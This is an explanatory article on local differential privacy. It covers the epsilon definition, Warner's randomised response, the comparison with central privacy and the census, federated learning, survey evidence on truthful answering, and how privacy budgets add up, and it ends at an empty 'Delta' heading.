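# Local differential privacy: its definition, the privacy budget epsilon, and its use in federated learning without a trusted server

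## The problem of a collector that people do not trust

Local differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for data that people send to someone they do not fully trust. Software on each person's phone or computer randomly changes the data before sending it, which limits how much the receiver can learn about that person. A number called epsilon (ε) sets this limit, and a smaller ε means the receiver can learn less. The random changes largely cancel out over many people, so the receiver can still estimate facts about the whole group. The idea grew out of randomised response, a 1965 survey method for sensitive questions. Google and Apple later built it into systems that gather usage data, and researchers have since applied it to federated learning, which trains a machine-learning model on data that stays on people's devices.

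A phone maker may want to know how many of its million users have epilepsy, perhaps to decide whether to build a seizure detector. The simplest method is for every phone to send its owner's answer, yes or no, to the company's server, which counts the answers. The company is then the *collector*, the party that receives people's reports and combines them. It holds medical information about a million people, though it needs only the total. The users' privacy depends on the company's good behaviour and luck, because an employee could look up a neighbour, a thief could copy the database, or a new owner could find another use for it.

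People can still be identified after their names are deleted from a dataset. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a medical database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against public voter rolls. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, describes the case in a draft guide to differential privacy and cites Sweeney's finding that those three items uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

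The phone maker can do better with either of two forms of differential privacy. In the *central* form, it collects the true answers and adds noise (random error) to the total before publishing it. In the *local* form, each phone adds noise to its own answer before sending it, so the company never receives the true answers.

### The local definition

In the local form each phone runs a *randomiser*, a random procedure R that turns the person's true value x into the report R(x) that the phone sends. For a yes-or-no question, R might send the true answer most of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The randomiser satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible reports,

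Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S]

Here Pr stands for probability, ∈ means "is in", and e is a constant, about 2.718. The chance that a phone sends a given report is at most e^ε times what that chance would be if its owner's true value were different. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a phone whose owner has epilepsy can send "yes" at most about 2.7 times as often as a phone whose owner does not. With ε = 0 the factor is 1, so both phones send each report with the same probability and the collector learns nothing about individuals or the group. With ε = 10 the factor is above 22,000, and a phone could send the true answer practically every time and still satisfy the definition.

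The inequality must hold for every pair of inputs in both directions, since x and x′ can swap places, so any report that is possible for one input must be possible for every other. A phone that replaces "yes" with one fixed code and "no" with another therefore fails for every finite ε, and a collector that works out the codes knows everybody's answer. The report must involve randomness. The bound applies to any set of reports S, as well as to each single report, because a report can contain more than a yes or a no. If a phone reports a number, for example, the collector may want to know whether it is above 50.

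Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, state the same condition with α in place of ε. They interpret it as a kind of plausible deniability, because any report the collector holds is nearly as likely to have come from one true value as from any other. The value of ε determines how close these likelihoods are. The condition makes no assumptions about what the collector already knows. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, explain that differential privacy avoids such assumptions because they would fail as soon as an adversary brought in outside information.

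### The central definition, and the census

The central definition looks almost the same, but it compares whole datasets. Let z be a dataset with one entry per person, and call z and z′ *neighbours* if they differ in exactly one person's entry. An algorithm A, which the collector runs on the full dataset, satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours z and z′ and every set S of results,

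Pr[A(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(z′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's entry has little effect on how likely any published result is. The collector sees all the true answers, and the guarantee covers only what the collector releases.

The standard way to meet this condition for a count is for the collector to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero that falls away evenly on both sides. Changing one person's answer moves the count by at most 1, so the collector sets the curve's width to 1/ε. Moving the centre of the curve by 1 then changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit the definition sets. The typical error is √2/ε, or about 1.4 people when ε = 1, however many users there are. If 8,000 of the phone maker's users have epilepsy, the company might publish 8,001 or 7,998.

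Central protection depends on a *trusted collector*, which people rely on to see their raw data, keep it safe and publish only protected results. The best-known example is the US census. Households send their true answers to the Census Bureau, and federal law requires the bureau to keep them confidential. From 1990 to 2010 the bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between records at random. It then realised that outsiders could rebuild individual records from the published tables. Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), writes that the bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because, among the methods that stopped this attack, it kept the statistics most useful. The bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide seats in Congress but, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data privacy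 concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) points out, it did add noise to the more detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts.

Those figures were less accurate than users were used to, and the US government has now turned against the method. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June 2026, bans "noise infusion" in all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Both agencies must instead publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold some. The ban covers new products only, so the 2020 results stand, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The bureau calls the change a positive shift towards accuracy. Desfontaines, who is scathing about it, expects future releases to be either far less useful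 or unsafe, because the agencies must still protect confidentiality but have lost the best tool for doing so. The order does not mention differential privacy by name, and it does not affect companies that collect randomised reports from phones.

### What changes when the noise moves to the device

| | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the raw data | The collector | Nobody but the person, on their own device |
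| Who adds the noise | The collector, to the result | Each device, to its own report |
| Whom people must trust | The collector, including its security | Whoever supplies the software on the device |
| What stays protected if someone hacks the server | Only the results already published; the thief gets the raw data | Each person's true value, within the limit that ε sets |

The last row shows much of the appeal of local differential privacy. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post for engineers, says of a break-in at a central collector: "Differential privacy provides no protection in this case". If the collector uses the local form, a thief who breaks into its server finds only noisy reports, and NIST gives this as the reason Google and Apple chose that form. One reader objected in a comment that assuming an unhackable server defeats the purpose of thinking about threats.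 The reply acknowledged that such assumptions will not always hold in practice, and said the post states them so that designers can judge whether they are reasonable.

The local guarantee is stronger than the central one. As *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) notes, a procedure that satisfies the local definition for some ε also satisfies the central definition for the same ε. In the simplest case, each phone sends one report. If one person's true value changes, only the probabilities of that person's possible reports change, each by a factor of at most e^ε, and the same bound applies to anything the collector computes from the reports. The reverse does not hold, because a central collector can publish a total that satisfies the central definition while storing everyone's true answers.

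Local differential privacy gives less accurate results than a central collector would, because every phone adds its own noise, whereas a central collector adds noise only once. Between 2008 and 2013, researchers proved that much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

"Protected by differential privacy" can therefore mean two quite different things, and the people who hand over their data may not find out which one applies. *Models Matter* designed and tested new explanations for both forms, and concluded that the existing ones leave people with wrong expectations about their privacy.

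### Curious collectors and cheating collectors

*The Local Model*, a reference page from the open-source privacy project OpenDP, divides collectors into trusted ones and adversarial ones, which try to breach people's privacy. Security researchers usually also ask how far an adversarial collector would go.

A *curious* collector follows the agreed procedure, shipping the software it promised and asking only the question it announced, but it keeps every report and tries to learn as much as it can from them. A *cheating* collector breaks the procedure. It might ask the same phone the epilepsy question a hundred times so that the noise averages out, or send one user a version of the software that skips the randomising step. A hacker who copies the server's files and leaves is in the same position as a curious collector, while one who takes over the server and sends instructions to the phones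 can do whatever a cheating collector can.

Once a properly randomised report has left the phone, nothing the collector does can weaken the privacy bound, even if it combines the report with other databases or sells it. Duchi and colleagues extend the definition to collectors that adjust their questions as they go. The randomiser for one person may then depend on the reports that earlier people sent, but the definition's inequality must hold whatever those reports were.

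The guarantee also depends on what the phone does before it sends a report. The phone has to run the real randomiser and limit how often it answers, since the ε values of repeated reports about the same person add up. OpenDP describes the local form as requiring no trust in the collector, which is right only if somebody else controls the randomising. The phone maker writes the operating system and owns the server, so it could cheat on the phone. Users still have to trust the phone's software, but outside experts have some chance of checking it, because they can take it apart on a phone they own, which they cannot do with a company's servers.

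### One round of federated learning

Suppose the phone maker also wants a keyboard that predicts the next word, but would prefer not to collect everyone's messages to train it. In federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's text and sends back the *update*, the list of changes that this training made to the model's numbers. The text stays on the phone. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to phones with more data, applies the average to the model, and starts the next round with another group of phones.

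The raw data stays on the phone, but in this basic version the server still sees each phone's update, which depends on what the owner typed. Under central differential privacy, the server receives the true updates and adds noise to their average, so users must trust the server with their updates. Under local differential privacy, the phone randomises its update before sending it. The update takes the place of x in the definition, so the bound must hold for any two updates that the phone could have produced. An update may contain millions of numbers, whereas the answer to the epilepsy question was a single yes or no.

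Adding noise on the phone does not by itself make a scheme locally private. A NIST post on private federated learning describes a version in which each participant adds a little noise to its update, and the noise is sufficient once the server has added all the updates together. This protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but it gives much less protection against a server that reads each update separately, because each carries only a small share of the noise.

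A cheating server chooses the model it sends out, so it could design one to make the returned update reveal more about the owner's text. If the phone randomises its update to satisfy full local differential privacy, the guarantee still holds, because the inequality applies to every pair of possible updates, including those that a rigged model would produce.

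## 1965: randomised response, a survey method for sensitive questions

Survey researchers faced the phone maker's problem decades earlier. People refuse to answer questions that embarrass or endanger them, or they lie. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner attributed this to modesty, fear of seeming bigoted and reluctance to tell strangers secrets. Interviewers usually tried harder to win people's confidence, but Warner doubted that this could achieve much on the most sensitive questions and proposed asking people to reveal less.

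Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population has evaded tax. Evaders are Group A and everyone else is Group B. Each interviewer carries a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight, then says "yes" if it points to their own group and "no" otherwise. The interviewer cannot tell whether a "yes" came from an evader whose spinner landed on A or an honest taxpayer whose spinner landed on B.

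Near the end of his paper, Warner mentions a simpler version, which is what most people now mean by *randomised response*. The person tells the truth with probability p and otherwise gives the opposite answer. An evader still says "yes" with probability p and an honest taxpayer with probability 1 − p, so the statistics are the same for both versions. Warner suspected, though, that the two might feel quite different to the person answering.

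*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes a version that uses a coin instead of a spinner. The respondent flips the coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Half of all answers are truthful because of the first flip, and half of the rest match the truth by chance, so the probability p of a true answer is 0.75.

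### From p to epsilon

Warner had no ε and described the protection by p alone. If p = 1/2, the answers contain no information, and if p = 1, the method is an ordinary survey. The value of ε for a given p comes from comparing how likely each report is under the two possible truths.

A person whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" with probability p. A person whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 1 − p. The ratio between these chances is p/(1 − p). For the report "no" the two probabilities change places, and the larger is again p/(1 − p) times the smaller. The local definition also covers sets of reports, but the only other set worth checking is "yes or no", which has probability 1 for everybody. With p above 1/2, then, the largest ratio is p/(1 − p). The definition allows at most e^ε, so the smallest ε that fits is

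ε = ln(p/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes a power of e. To go the other way, write e^ε · (1 − p) = p and solve for p:

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The coin version has p/(1 − p) = 3, so its ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

| ε | p, the chance of a true report | Reversed answers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 475 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 119 |
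| 4 | 0.982 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.3 |

At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the answers are false, so anyone who reported "yes" can credibly say that the spinner reversed their answer. At ε = 8, the spinner reverses only about one answer in 3,000, so that claim has very little credibility.

### Why the protection has to come from chance

Organisations often try to protect data with a fixed rule, such as *hashing* a phone number (scrambling it into a code by a set recipe) or rounding a salary to the nearest 10,000. Both rules fail the local definition, as the fixed codes for "yes" and "no" did earlier.

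Under the rounding rule, a salary of 35,100 always produces the report "40,000" and a salary of 34,900 never does, so the definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which is false for any ε. A fixed rule satisfies the definition only if it sends the same report for everybody, and then the collector learns nothing. Hashing is also weak in practice, because a collector who knows the hash function can hash every possible phone number and look for the match.

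Publishing exact totals fails in a similar way. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires Rick, and then announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that Rick earns $630,000. If the company had added some random error to both figures, the change could have come from Rick's salary or from the error.

The random result must also stay hidden. If the interviewer could see where Warner's spinner landed, they could work out the truth from every answer. Software on a phone must likewise keep its random numbers secret and hard to predict.

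### Recovering the share

Let π be the true share of people whose answer is "yes". The "yes" reports come from two sources, true ones from that group and false ones from everyone else, so the chance that a randomly chosen person reports "yes" is

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + π(2p − 1)

The collector does not know λ but can estimate it by the observed share of "yes" reports, Y/n, where Y is the number of "yes" reports and n the number of people. Solving the equation for π gives Warner's estimator:

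π̂ = (Y/n − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The subtraction removes the "yes" reports that would arrive even if nobody's true answer were "yes". The reversals also shrink differences in the true share by the factor 2p − 1, and the division undoes this. The average of Y/n is λ, so the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the survey is the true share.

The variance, the usual measure of how much an estimate scatters, comes from the same formula. The share of "yes" reports has variance λ(1 − λ)/n, and dividing by 2p − 1 multiplies that by 1/(2p − 1)². Substituting for λ and simplifying splits the result into two parts:

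Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The left-hand part is the ordinary sampling error of any survey. The rest is the error added by the spinner, which in terms of ε equals e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²).

Suppose 10,000 people take part, the true share is 30% and ε = 1. Then p is 0.731 and the collector should expect about 4,076 "yes" reports. It subtracts the 2,689 that would come from 10,000 people whose true answer was "no", which leaves 1,387, and divides by 0.462 to get an estimate of 3,000 people, or 30%. The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is about 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.46 if everyone had told the truth. The collector would need roughly 54,000 people to reduce the error to 0.46 points.

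Precision falls quickly as protection gets stronger. With the same 10,000 people, the standard error is 2.0 points at ε = 0.5 and 10 points at ε = 0.1, where it is hard to tell 30% from 15%. When ε is small, the spinner's part of the variance is close to 1/(nε²), so halving ε requires about four times as many people for the same precision. Cook writes in *Randomized response and local differential privacy* that the local form "scales up well, but it doesn't scale down well".

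Randomised response is also less useful for rare traits. In the earlier example, 8,000 of the phone maker's million users had epilepsy. With ε = 1, randomised response would give a count with a typical error of about 960 people, compared with 1.4 for a trusted collector. If only 500 users had the condition, the estimate would often be negative. Warner noted this possibility in a footnote, and collectors commonly replace negative estimates with zero.

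### More than two answers

Warner saw that his method could handle questions with several answers. To estimate how a population divides into five income classes, an interviewer could ask a yes-or-no question about each class and have the person spin for each one. This protects privacy less than a single question does, because moving a person from one class to another changes two of their true answers, one from "yes" to "no" and the other from "no" to "yes". The largest ratio is therefore (p/(1 − p))², and ε doubles.

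Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright proved in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (2013) that Warner's approach is close to the most accurate that local privacy permits. They use this form with the doubling built in. Each person's value becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 marking their answer, and the randomiser keeps each digit with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1 that probability is 0.622, the figure the table gives for ε = 0.5.

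The more direct extension is *k-ary randomised response*, for a question with k possible answers. The person gives their true answer with probability p, and each of the other k − 1 answers with a smaller probability q:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)  and  q = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

A person sends any given report with probability p or q, depending on their true answer, so the largest ratio is p/q = e^ε. With k = 2 the formula reduces to Warner's. The collector estimates the share of people with a given answer much as before, by subtracting q from the share of reports that name it and dividing the result by p − q.

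People report their true answer less often as the number of choices grows. At ε = 1, they report it 73% of the time with two choices, 28% with eight and 2% with 128. With 10,000 people, the standard error of the estimated share for a rare answer is about 1.4 percentage points with five choices and 6.6 with 128. Writing each answer as a row of 0s and 1s, one digit per choice, and randomising each digit separately gives an error of about 2 points in both cases, because each digit has only two possible values however many choices there are.

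So the better method depends on k. Purdue University's lecture slides *Local Differential Privacy (Part 1)* recommend k-ary response when k is below 3e^ε + 2, which means up to ten answers at ε = 1 and up to 165 at ε = 4. For longer lists, they recommend a refined version of the row of digits. Nearly all the digits are zeros, so this version is designed to keep zeros from turning into false ones. It keeps a true 1 half the time and turns a 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

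### Numbers

If the phone maker wants average daily screen time instead, each phone can add Laplace noise to its own figure. The phone needs to know the range in which the figure can lie, since the noise has to be able to hide the difference between any two possible values. For a value x between a and b, the randomiser reports

R(x) = x + Laplace noise of width (b − a)/ε

Changing the true value moves the centre of the noise curve by at most b − a, so the curve's height at any report changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as with the central collector's noisy count.

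Screen time lies between 0 and 24 hours, so at ε = 1 the noise has a width of 24 hours and a standard deviation of about 34 hours. Someone who used their phone for three hours might report −20 or 41. Averaging over 10,000 people still leaves an error of about 20 minutes. The phone maker could cut this to about 8 minutes by counting anyone above ten hours as exactly ten, but the average would then be too low if many people passed the limit.

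The Purdue slides favour a method that sends a single bit. The phone first rounds x hours of screen time to 24 with probability x/24 and to 0 otherwise. Three hours becomes 24 one time in eight, so the rounded figure is right on average. The phone then applies Warner's randomised response to the rounded figure. At ε = 1 the standard deviation of one person's corrected report is at most about 26 hours, against 34 for Laplace noise. With weaker protection, Laplace noise can be more accurate, because the random rounding adds error however large ε is. At ε = 4 the one-bit method's standard deviation can reach 12 hours, against 8.5 for Laplace noise.

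### Do people answer more truthfully?

Everything so far assumes that people follow the instructions, as did Warner's comparison of his method with ordinary surveys. In one of his cases, 60% of the population belongs to Group A, a tenth of them lie about it when asked directly, and 1,000 people take part. Direct questions then give an answer about 6 points too low. With p = 0.7, randomised response has 0.4 times the *mean square error* of direct questions, a measure that combines scatter with systematic bias. With p = 0.6 it does worse than direct questions, at 1.62 times, but doubling the sample brings that down to 0.84, because a larger sample reduces scatter but not the bias from lying. Warner described these as potential gains that depended on how far people actually cooperated.

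To test cooperation properly, researchers need to know who is lying. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, used dice games for this. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered a $2 bonus for winning. In one version, players privately predicted a roll, rolled an online die and then said whether they had been right. Honest players win one time in six, so the researchers calculated from the excess of claimed wins that about a quarter of the players had cheated. They then asked players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or through one of three variants of randomised response.

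Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Two of the variants did little or no better, including the *forced-response* method, in which some people are told at random to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. Under the *crosswise model*, almost 30% of cheaters admitted it. People see the sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as whether their mother's birthday falls in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. The birthday replaces the spinner, with p at about one in six. This works as well as a p of five in six, because an answer that is true a sixth of the time reveals as much as one that is true five sixths of the time.

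The crosswise model also made about 11% of the honest players look like cheaters. In a second game, where the researchers had recorded every roll, about 5% of players cheated. Direct questioning gave an accurate estimate of this rate, while the crosswise estimate was about 8 percentage points too high. The forced-response estimate was slightly negative, so some people must have refused to say "yes" when the random outcome required it. Overall, none of the three variants performed better than direct questioning.

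That result weakens much of the earlier evidence for the method. Most studies have no record of the truth, so they assume that a higher rate of admissions is more accurate. In the crosswise model, however, respondents who answer at random push the estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents did so, a habit that nobody had would appear to have a prevalence of 10%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) cites studies in which between 2% and 19% of respondents admitted answering at random.

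*Nothing but the truth?* (Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch, 2021) reports more favourable results from a survey of 1,946 students about a sensitive driving habit. The crosswise estimate was higher than the direct one and, unlike the direct one, did not change when the researchers told students to fake a good impression. But random answers would also produce a high estimate that such instructions don't affect, so these results don't show whether the students answered honestly.

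*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers experiments from 2017 to 2021 on ways to stop people giving flattering answers. Of the 19 that used randomised response or a relative of it, 8 reduced the bias. The success rate rises to 73% if eight experiments from a single paper, designed to make the method fail, are excluded, but Zaal and colleagues still say that they can draw no firm conclusions. All 18 experiments that reworded the question to make an awkward answer easier to give succeeded, though they came from only four papers. In the experiments designed to make randomised response fail, people ignored the randomising device most often when it required them to look guilty of something they had not done. *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) develops statistical corrections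 for people who say "no" to protect themselves, whatever the device tells them.

Randomised response never became a routine survey tool. Singh, Bhattacharyya and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *A Shiny Application for Conducting Electronic Surveys Using Randomized Response Techniques*, say that researchers rarely use it outside academic work because they think it confuses respondents and is hard to administer. Software removes much of that difficulty, because a phone can randomise the answer automatically, so respondents don't have to follow the instructions, use a spinner or give a false "yes" themselves.

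Users still have to decide whether to share their data, and explaining the protection seems to make them more willing. In the experiments in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), people shared more of their most sensitive information when the researchers told them that differential privacy would protect it.

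## 2003 to 2008: the formal definition and what epsilon means

Warner's p describes the protection given by one method. By the early 2000s computer scientists were devising many other ways to scramble data before it left a customer's computer, but they had no agreed way to compare them. Evfimievski's *Randomization in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* describes a shop that wants to know the ages and incomes of people who buy DVD players. Each customer's computer alters its own record before sending it, so that the shop can learn the overall pattern without learning much about any one customer.

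The privacy measures then in use could miss serious leaks. One was the width of the range in which the collector could place the true value. Suppose every true value lies either between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5, and the computer adds a random amount between −1 and 1. This measure gives a width of 2, yet every report reveals which group the value belongs to, because the lower group never produces a report above 2 and the upper group never produces one below 3. Another measure averaged what the collector learns over all reports, so rare leaks barely affected it, however serious. In the same example, a report below −0.99 proves that the true value is below 0.01, but only about one customer in 80,000 sends such a report.

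In one of Evfimievski's examples, ten million customers each buy ten items from a range of 10,000. The computer keeps each item with probability 20% and otherwise swaps it for a random one, so about four items in five are false. Suppose 1% of customers bought all of a particular set of three items, 5% bought two of the three, and the rest bought one or none. After the swaps, about 814 baskets contain all three items, and about 800 of those customers really bought all three, because random swaps from a range of 10,000 rarely produce the set. A collector that sees the three items in a report can raise its estimate of the probability that the customer bought all three from 1% to 98%.

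### A limit on what one report can reveal

Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003), in *Limiting privacy breaches in privacy preserving data mining*, found a condition that rules out such jumps. Gehrke explains the condition in the slides *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*. For a low probability α and a high probability β, an *α-to-β privacy breach* occurs when a person's report raises the probability the collector gives to some statement about that person from at most α to at least β. The basket example contains a 1%-to-98% breach.

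Checking for breaches directly is hopeless, since there are far too many statements to check and the answer depends on how common each true value is, which the collector is still trying to find out. The 2003 condition avoids both problems by looking only at the randomiser. A randomiser is *at most γ-amplifying* if, for every possible report y and every two true values x and x′, the chance of sending y from x is at most γ times the chance of sending it from x′. Such a randomiser can never cause an α-to-β breach, about any statement, as long as

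γ < β(1 − α) / (α(1 − β))

A breach from 5% to 50% is impossible if γ is below 19, and a breach from 1% to 98% is impossible if γ is below 4,851. No randomiser with a finite γ can raise anyone's belief from 50% to 100%.

With γ = e^ε, this is the definition of local differential privacy. The 2003 version covers single reports, and summing the probabilities of the reports in a set extends it to sets.

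### Epsilon as a limit on odds

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief. Let A be a statement about a person, such as "she has epilepsy". The odds of A are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 1% suspicion has odds of 1 to 99. When an observer sees the report y,

odds of A after y = odds of A before y × Pr[y if A is true] / Pr[y if A is false]

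Each of the two probabilities on the right is an average over the true values that fit its condition. The local definition keeps the chances of sending y from any two true values within a factor of e^ε of each other, so the two averages are also within that factor. One report can therefore multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, whatever the observer believed beforehand. Raising the observer's probability from α to β would require multiplying the odds by β(1 − α)/(α(1 − β)), which is the 2003 threshold.

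| ε | Most a report can multiply the odds by | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.7% |

Warner's randomised response reaches this limit exactly. In the phone maker's case, 0.8% of users have epilepsy, so at ε = 1 a "yes" raises the probability that a user has it to 2.1%, and a "no" lowers it to 0.3%. A fall in probability can reveal as much as a rise, for instance by exposing someone who falsely claims to vote. Agrawal and Haritsa, in *A Framework for High-Accuracy Privacy-Preserving Mining*, restate the 2003 result and note that the same condition on γ rules out both large rises and large falls.

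### Epsilon as a limit on guessing

Suppose now that the observer knows the true value is one of two, x or x′, thinks them equally likely, and has to guess from the report. The odds start at 1 and cannot rise above e^ε, so the guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and wrong with probability at least

1 / (1 + e^ε)

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, use this bound to explain their focus on ε between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.25 the observer is wrong at least 43% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. The minimum falls to 27% at ε = 1, 1.8% at ε = 4 and 0.03% at ε = 8. Randomised response again meets the bound exactly, because the observer's best guess is the reported answer, which is false with the minimum probability.

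An observer may care more about one kind of mistake than the other. An insurer looking for people with epilepsy might accept missing many of them if it rarely flagged anyone without it. The insurer chooses which reports to treat as proof of epilepsy, and the definition limits how much more often people with epilepsy send those reports than people without it. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of people without epilepsy can catch at most 2.7 times that share of people with it, or 13.6%. At ε = 4, it could catch up to 98%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies the same trade-off to several looser versions of the definition, with the 2020 census in mind.

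In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) say that, judged by the guessing test, the definition is "almost vacuous" when ε is much greater than 1, and that this is why the usual advice is to make ε a small constant. They defend larger values for model training, arguing that the observer there has little prior knowledge.

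### What the guarantee does not promise

Both readings concern only what an observer learns about a person from that person's own report, not from other people's reports. Suppose the phone maker finds that most users of a pill-reminder app have epilepsy. Anyone who knows that Anna uses the app then has reason to suspect that she has epilepsy, even if her phone never sent a report.

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard in 1977. As Bailie, Gong and Meng describe it in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (2024), a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let someone determine a person's record more accurately than they could without those statistics. By that standard, the finding about the app is a disclosure about Anna, and so is almost any other statistic worth publishing. Differential privacy makes a narrower promise. As Kasiviswanathan and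 colleagues put it, whether a person supplies real or fake information makes almost no difference to the result, so Anna cannot protect herself from the finding by lying or staying out.

If a condition is strongly inherited, a brother's report is also evidence about his sister, and her own ε does not include that evidence. With identical twins who always share the trait, an observer gets two reports about the same fact.

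The local guarantee also hides only a person's answer, not the fact that they answered. If the phone maker asked its epilepsy question only of people who had visited a neurologist, the arrival of a person's report would itself reveal the visit.

### From one report to a whole system

The 2003 condition dealt with a single report, but a collector may want to ask the same person many things. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition of central differential privacy. Duchi and colleagues also credit them with the more general form of the local definition, in which a person's randomiser may depend on other people's earlier reports. The 2008 paper by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues then defined a local system as a whole. The paper mainly compared what such systems can learn with what a trusted collector can, but its definitions have lasted just as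 well.

In that paper, a *local randomiser* is an algorithm that satisfies ε-differential privacy on a dataset containing one person. Any two such datasets are neighbours because they differ in at most one entry, so the inequality from the central definition has to hold between every pair of true values, which is the local definition.

A *local algorithm* can reach the data only by naming a person and a randomiser, and it gets back the randomised report. It may return to the same person as often as it likes, and may choose later questions in the light of earlier reports. If it uses randomisers with parameters ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ on one person, it is ε-local only if

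ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ ≤ ε

for every person. The phone maker could ask each user about epilepsy at ε = 0.5, migraine at 0.3 and insomnia at 0.2, and the whole system would be 1-local. The total that all reports about one person may use up is the *privacy budget*.

The sum appears in the definition because of two facts about differential privacy. The first is that nothing a collector does to a report afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the collector applies some procedure g to the report, and let T be any set of results. The result lands in T exactly when the report lands in the set S of reports that g turns into members of T. The definition already covers S, so

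Pr[g(R(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[g(R(x′)) ∈ T]

If g is random, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of that randomness, and therefore on average. Researchers call this property *post-processing*. It fails if g uses the true value again, so the raw answer must never reach the collector by another route.

The second fact is *composition*, which means that the epsilons of successive reports add up. A phone sends a report y₁ from a randomiser with ε₁ and then, using fresh random numbers, a report y₂ from one with ε₂. The probability of the pair is the probability of y₁ times the probability of y₂ given y₁. Replacing x by x′ changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂, so it changes their product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The argument still works if the collector picks the second question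 after seeing y₁, and it extends to any number of reports. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, calls composition the most important property of differential privacy.

Thirty reports at ε = 1 therefore use a total budget of 30. If they all answer the epilepsy question, an observer can take the majority answer, which is right about 99.6% of the time, compared with 73% for a single answer. Only reports that use fresh random numbers add to the total. A phone that sends a copy of its first randomised answer every day uses only 1, because copying is post-processing.

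A collector with several questions can divide either the budget or the people among them. *Local differential privacy* (Smith, 2017) describes the second method, which randomly assigns each person to a group that answers one question. Suppose there are ten questions, 10,000 people, a total ε of 1 and a true share of 30%. If everybody answers every question at ε = 0.1, the standard error is the 10 percentage points worked out earlier. If 1,000 people answer each question at ε = 1, it is about 3.4 points. Dividing the people is better because cutting ε to a tenth reduces accuracy about as much as losing 99% of the respondents, while splitting them into ten groups loses only 90% of the respondents to each question.

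Privacy budgets also add up across organisations. Smith and Ullman (2021), in *Lecture 5*, imagine two hospitals with some patients in common, each running its own differentially private analysis. For a patient in both datasets, the two ε values add together, even if neither hospital knows about the other's analysis. The same happens to someone whose phone maker, browser and bank each collect randomised reports. Each company can state its own ε honestly without anyone calculating that person's total.

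The earlier argument that local privacy implies central privacy covered one report per phone. Composition and post-processing also extend it to any number of reports. In an ε-local algorithm, changing a person's true value changes the combined probability of all their reports by a factor of at most e^ε, so the algorithm is also ε-differentially private in the central sense.

### Delta

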